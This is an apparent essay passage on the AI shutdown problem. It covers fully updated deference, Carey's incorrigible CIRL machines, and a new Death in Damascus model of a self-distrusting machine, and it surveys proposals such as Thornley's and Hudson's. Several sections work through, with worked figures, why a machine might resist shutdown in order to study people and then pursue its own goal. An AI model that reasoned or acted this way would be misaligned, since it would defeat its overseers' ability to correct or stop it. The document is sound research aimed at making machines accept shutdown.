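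Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their game, the human's choice is the machine's only source of information about what she wants. If the machine had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needed from those sources, and then decide for itself. The problem of fully updated deference starts from this possibility and concerns a machine that has learned all it can from people and still disagrees with them.

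## Can Death in Damascus model a machine that accepts shutdown?

The machine in the off-switch game defers because, unlike earlier designs, it treats its estimate of utility as uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw this uncertainty as a natural way to give machines a reason to accept correction. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains why that reason might not last, and suggests Death in Damascus as a model for a machine whose reason would last.

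Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the original idea with a machine told to maximise whatever you have written on a sheet of paper sealed in an envelope. You won't let the machine read the paper, so it guesses that you wrote "paperclips" and starts making some. When you object, it concludes that it guessed wrong and stops.

### The sixth policy

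Arbital's machine assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of three utility functions, G₁, G₂ and G₃, being its true goal. No single outcome is close to the best for all three. The machine also believes that human behaviour depends on which goal is correct, so that people left to themselves would achieve that goal fairly well.

The machine has started to favour G₁ when it sees its programmers approaching the shutdown button. It infers that G₁ is wrong and gives G₂ and G₃ a probability of 1/2 each. Suppose that it would score 100 by pursuing the correct goal, 0 by pursuing a wrong one, and 50 by a compromise between G₂ and G₃, while the humans would score 70 without it. (Arbital gives no figures.)

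| Policy | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Keep pursuing G₁ | 0 |
| Switch to G₂ | 50 |
| Switch to G₃ | 50 |
| Pursue a compromise between G₂ and G₃ | 50 |
| Shut down and leave things to the humans | 70 |

Let c be the outcome of the machine's best compromise, and let h₂ and h₃ be what the humans would bring about if G₂ or G₃ were correct. Arbital's condition for preferring shutdown is

½ G₂(c) + ½ G₃(c) < ½ G₂(h₂) + ½ G₃(h₃)

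The machine may therefore shut down even if it thinks people are much less capable than it is, because they would pursue the correct goal and it would have to hedge. But hedging is sometimes better than shutting down. If G₂ is to make paperclips and G₃ is to make staples, filling half the universe with each probably scores better than anything people would do.

Arbital then adds a sixth policy, in which the machine avoids being shut down, learns all it can about which goal is correct, and pursues that goal. With the figures above, this scores 100 if the machine is sure to learn the correct goal. A machine that fails to learn it can still score 50 by compromising, so the sixth policy beats shutdown if the chance of success is above 40 per cent. The machine had a reason to defer to the humans because of what they know, but that knowledge is a better reason to study them and then act alone.

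The machine can reason this way before it has learned anything. If its designers can predict that the machine will eventually want to act without interference, a sufficiently intelligent machine can too, and it will resist shutdown now so that it can act later.

One could try to block the sixth policy by making the machine believe that no observation could tell it whether G₂ or G₃ is correct, but Arbital argues that this belief conflicts with the machine's reason for shutting down. The machine defers because people would act differently depending on which goal is correct, so it can find out which is correct by watching them. If people would do the same thing either way, and the result would be good by both goals, the machine can probably find something even better by both. If nothing could ever settle the question, it will average over the two goals and act as if the average were its fixed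 goal.

### Is the starting point to blame?

Let T be the goal that the machine would have after seeing all the evidence it could reasonably collect. If T matches what people want, they have no need to correct the machine. But if T is far from what they want, the machine has much the same reasons to resist them as if they had given it T as a fixed goal.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives worked examples of machines that are faulty from the start. In the simplest, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to a human, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. One machine in ten has a sign error and counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. A faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, and continues even if she tells it to shut down partway through. Across all machines, faulty or not, this error causes the loss of 50 in 5 per cent of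 games. That is an average loss of 2.5 per game, when the most anyone can gain in a game is 2.

If the programmers hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown instruction, the human can gain 0.9 on average by recommending the safe action and then telling the machine to shut down. The shutdown stops a faulty machine before it does any harm. But if a faulty machine can avoid the shutdown button, it will, because it expects to gain by doing so.

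Defenders of uncertain goals argue that such cases do not undermine their approach. They say that if the machine reasons well and considers the correct goal possible, but still refuses to be shut down, it is probably right that people would be worse off without it. If it does not consider the correct goal possible, the problem is that its designers included too few goals.

Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley research centre that developed this approach, made a similar point in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky published by Astral Codex Ten. Russell said that a machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had assigned the true goal zero probability. He added that staying on to observe is itself an action, and that the machine should let people veto it unless it is sure to be harmless. Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops asking questions when it expects no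 more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people can now write to end up far from human values. Even a perfect rule would not produce a machine that allowed correction, although that machine would never need it.

The defenders seem right that the trouble starts with a bad list of goals or a bad learning rule. But people want to be able to shut a machine down in case they have made such a mistake. Uncertainty is a poor safeguard if it makes the machine defer only when they haven't made one, although it may still be useful while the machine has a lot to learn.

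Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more hopeful, because a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. If carrying on would normally gain 10 points but a catastrophe would lose 10,000, the machine should want to shut down when the request raises its estimated probability of catastrophe above about 0.1 per cent. Thorstad accepts that this might not work on a machine that was badly confused about human preferences or cared little about them, but thinks anyone who expects such a machine has to argue for that assumption. The argument also relies on the request being informative, so a machine that had already taken the request into account and still thought it safe to carry on would not shut down.

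### A doubt that cannot be averaged away

Arbital describes the hard problem of corrigibility as building a machine that sees itself as its programmers see it. They think they may have made mistakes in its design, including in how it learns what they want. Having the machine assign a probability to such mistakes is not enough, because it would still do whatever came out best on average. If it also believed that its goal depended on facts about the programmers, a sufficiently advanced machine might take them apart to study them, update on what it found, and carry on.

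Arbital therefore proposes that the machine allow for a kind of error that "isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over". The machine would distrust the formula it uses to infer its goal from people's behavior, so it would let them watch and correct it instead of extracting information from them and then ignoring them. The hope is that this attitude has a simple core that would be the same if aliens were building the machine. One way to find that core might be to have the machine imagine building another machine while prone to error, and ask how it would want that machine to behave.

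It is hard to say what such self-doubt would consist of, because a machine that sees people heading for the shutdown button will normally revise its beliefs and then trust the revised ones.

The man in Death in Damascus expects his choice to be wrong even after he takes Death's warning into account. Arbital suggests that a machine should have the same kind of belief about its goal. It would believe that whatever it concludes, at any level of reflection, will be wrong, and that people would do better. It would see their attempt to shut it down as evidence of this, and would expect its conclusion to stay wrong even after it takes that evidence into account. The only exception would be the conclusion that it should shut down. Arbital presents this as a direction for research, not a solution, and expresses doubt that any decision theory's treatment of Death in Damascus can be adapted for the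 purpose.

### What would play Death's part?

Arbital does not turn the suggestion into a decision problem. The following model, its figures and the conclusions drawn from it are new here.

A machine has two possible goals, A and B, and thinks each is equally likely to be the true one. It can pursue either goal or shut down. If it shuts down, people will pursue the true goal less effectively than the machine could.

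| | A is the true goal | B is the true goal |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue A | 100 | 0 |
| Pursue B | 0 | 100 |
| Shut down | 40 | 40 |

The machine also believes there is a 90% chance that whichever goal it ends up pursuing will be the wrong one. This has to be a belief about what it will do, because a coherent machine that knows its own opinions cannot think both that A is probably its true goal and that this opinion is probably wrong. But it can expect to pursue the wrong goal, as the man in Damascus expects to ride to the wrong city.

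An ordinary design flaw cannot put a machine in the position of the man in Death in Damascus, because the machine can correct for the flaw once it knows about it. If one of Carey's faulty machines discovered its sign error, it could reverse the sign and carry on with more confidence than before. Similarly, if only the machine's first conclusion about A and B is wrong nine times in ten, it can pursue the other goal and expect to score 90. For the machine to be in the man's position, the flaw must also affect whatever it decides after allowing for the flaw, after allowing for that adjustment, and so on, just as Death predicts the man's final choice and not only his first one.

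Reversal would not help much if there were a thousand possible goals, because knowing that one was wrong would leave 999. But with that many goals, the machine could accept shutdown without thinking it was anti-reliable. If it were merely guessing, pursuing any one goal would be worth 0.1 and shutting down would be worth 40, so every theory would recommend shutdown. Keeping it this uncertain is difficult, because people can score 40 only if they act on the true goal to some extent, and the machine could learn from watching them.

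So something must turn every final choice into a mistake. A saboteur could do this in three ways:

- He predicts which goal the machine will pursue, and makes the other one its true goal before it decides, by writing it in the envelope.
- The true goal is already fixed. He knows what it is, and builds the machine so that its deliberation usually ends with the other one.
- He waits until the machine has decided, then reprograms it to pursue whichever goal is wrong.

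The envelope version is closest to Gibbard and Harper's story, but it misdescribes people, whose wishes don't depend on predictions about a machine. Biased deliberation is closer to what designers fear, but for the machine to miss the true goal after every revision, the bias would have to depend on what that goal is. A careless programmer is unlikely to produce such a bias by accident.

### Which machines would shut down?

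An evidential machine shuts down however the saboteur works, because pursuing either goal has a news value of 0.1 × 100 = 10 and shutting down has a news value of 40. The other theories do not always give this result.

| How the choice becomes a mistake | Evidential | Functional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The saboteur picks the true goal after predicting the choice | Shuts down | Shuts down | Carries on |
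| The saboteur biases the deliberation | Shuts down | Carries on | Carries on |
| The saboteur reprograms the machine after it decides | Shuts down | Shuts down | Shuts down |

A causal machine carries on in the first two cases because nothing it does can affect which goal is true. As with the two cities, pursuing at least one of the goals is always worth 50 or more to it, so shutting down is like the coin toss that the causal agent in Damascus would not buy. If people could score 60 without the machine, shutting down would be more like hiring the guide, and a causal machine that deliberated to equilibrium would shut down.

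A functional machine shuts down in the envelope case if the saboteur predicts it by modelling its reasoning, because the envelope would contain a different goal if the machine's decision procedure had a different output. When the saboteur has only biased its deliberation, a different output would not change the true goal, so the functional machine reasons as the causal one does. In the last case, deciding on either goal causes the machine to pursue the wrong one, so every theory recommends shutting down, but the problem is no longer unstable.

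Ratificationists can also choose shutdown in the first two cases. No option is ratifiable, because a machine that had decided to shut down would still think A and B equally likely and value pursuing each at 50. Lexical ratificationism then falls back on news value, which favours shutdown. Graded ratifiability gives the same result, since a machine that had decided to shut down would value shutting down 10 points below pursuing a goal, while one that had decided to pursue a goal would value pursuing it 30 points below shutting down.

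The model handles the sixth policy, at least for an evidential machine. If the machine resists shutdown, studies people for years and then picks a goal, it still expects to pick the wrong one nine times in ten. The policy is therefore worth 10, and the machine prefers to shut down.

A causal machine also assigns a value of 10 to waiting and choosing later, because it treats its later choice as an event to predict, just as the buyer does when paying on Monday to avoid Tuesday's offer. It also prefers shutting down to waiting. But if it can act at once, it will pursue whichever goal currently looks better, which is worth at least 50 to it. This is worse for its makers than the sixth policy, because the machine neither shuts down nor learns anything before acting.

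Even the evidential machine could stop being willing to shut down as it learned about itself. Suppose it saw from its own code that the saboteur had biased it towards A. Its choice would then give it no further evidence about the true goal, as in Eells's defence of evidential decision theory, so it could pursue B with confidence. To prevent this, the flaw would have to stay hidden from the machine, which might be much better than its makers at finding flaws.

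### Why must shutdown be exempt?

So far we have assumed that deciding to shut down is not evidence that shutting down is a mistake. Suppose instead that the flaw affects this decision too, so that people achieve nothing nine times out of ten when the machine decides to shut down. Shutting down is then worth 0.1 × 40 = 4, while pursuing a goal is still worth 10, so the evidential machine does not shut down. So a machine that distrusted all its decisions equally would have no particular reason to let people switch it off.

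Arbital makes shutdown an explicit exception, but the machine would need some reason to believe in the exception. Perhaps recognising that it cannot be trusted with a goal is much easier than working out the right goal, so a simpler part of the machine could do it. Carey similarly suggests that obedience to a shutdown command should depend on as little as possible, but for a different reason, which is that designers are more likely to get one small, verified module right than all of a machine's prior beliefs and rewards.

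A verified module would not make self-distrust redundant, because Carey's hard-coded machine still had a motive to avoid the button. The evidential machine in the model has no such motive, since it expects to do worse by staying on. But it acts on its judgment that it should shut down, and it trusts that judgment fully.

The larger problem is that the machine's belief about itself would probably be false. Its makers worry that it will arrive at one particular wrong goal, T, not that its errors will change to defeat every correction. They could try to train it to believe that its errors will change in this way, but a capable machine would examine the evidence. If it could foresee eventually rejecting the belief, Arbital's point about foreseeable updates would apply again, and the machine might resist shutdown from the start.

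### Learning from one's own record

A less drastic proposal is for the machine to check how reliable it is in situations like its present one. A ruler may believe that he could help more people if he had complete power, yet hold back because he knows how often that belief has led to disaster. A machine that was about to disable its off switch could simulate itself learning what many imaginary people value, using people whose true values it already knew. If it was usually wrong in these simulations when it wanted to disable the switch, it would leave the switch alone.

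This would help with some flaws, but the machine has to generate the imaginary people from its own model of human beings. If it wrongly assumes that people want the world kept in some ideal state forever, the imaginary people will want that too, so the machine will do well in its simulations and see no reason to doubt itself.

Critics also find this kind of pessimism about one's own reasoning self-contradictory. Someone who thinks "my reasoning may be wrong" has some standard of rightness in mind, so it seems he could do whatever is most likely to meet it. If he can't tell what that is, he can average over the possibilities. People may stay pessimistic only because they use several inconsistent rules of thumb and lack the time to reconcile them.

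The criticism is fair for ideal reasoners, but it is not an objection to checking one's record. A machine that leaves its off switch alone because of its record has done what the critics recommend. It has corrected for a known bias, as the doctor does when she lowers her confidence to 70 per cent, and it trusts the corrected judgment. The criticism is a stronger objection to Arbital's proposal, in which the machine still distrusts its conclusion after every correction.

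### Accepting shutdown without self-distrust

Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* proves that, under some innocuous-seeming conditions, a machine that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and one that prefers the button to be pressed will try to get it pressed. This suggests changing the machine's preferences rather than its beliefs about its own reasoning.

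In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training machines to have no preference between courses of events in which they run for different lengths of time, so that they will not give up anything to delay or hasten shutdown. These preferences are incomplete, because making one course better or worse does not create a preference between them.

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) instead rewards each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the machine could refuse changes to that goal without sacrificing anything, and adds a small bonus for accepting changes. The machine then gains nothing by unplugging its off switch, and the bonus makes leaving it connected and accepting the change the best option.

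Two further proposals rank safety above everything else. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the machine's other tasks, so no amount of success at those tasks could justify ignoring it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses separate rewards for safety, which the machine must satisfy before it considers the reward for its task.

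Thorstad objects that a machine trained on Thornley's plan gives up benefits it could have gained by running longer. In one example, such a machine collects coins in a small grid and can press a button that lets it run longer. It presses the button only about half the time, no matter how many extra coins it could collect. But the machine can be completely confident in its own reasoning and still have no motive to resist shutdown.
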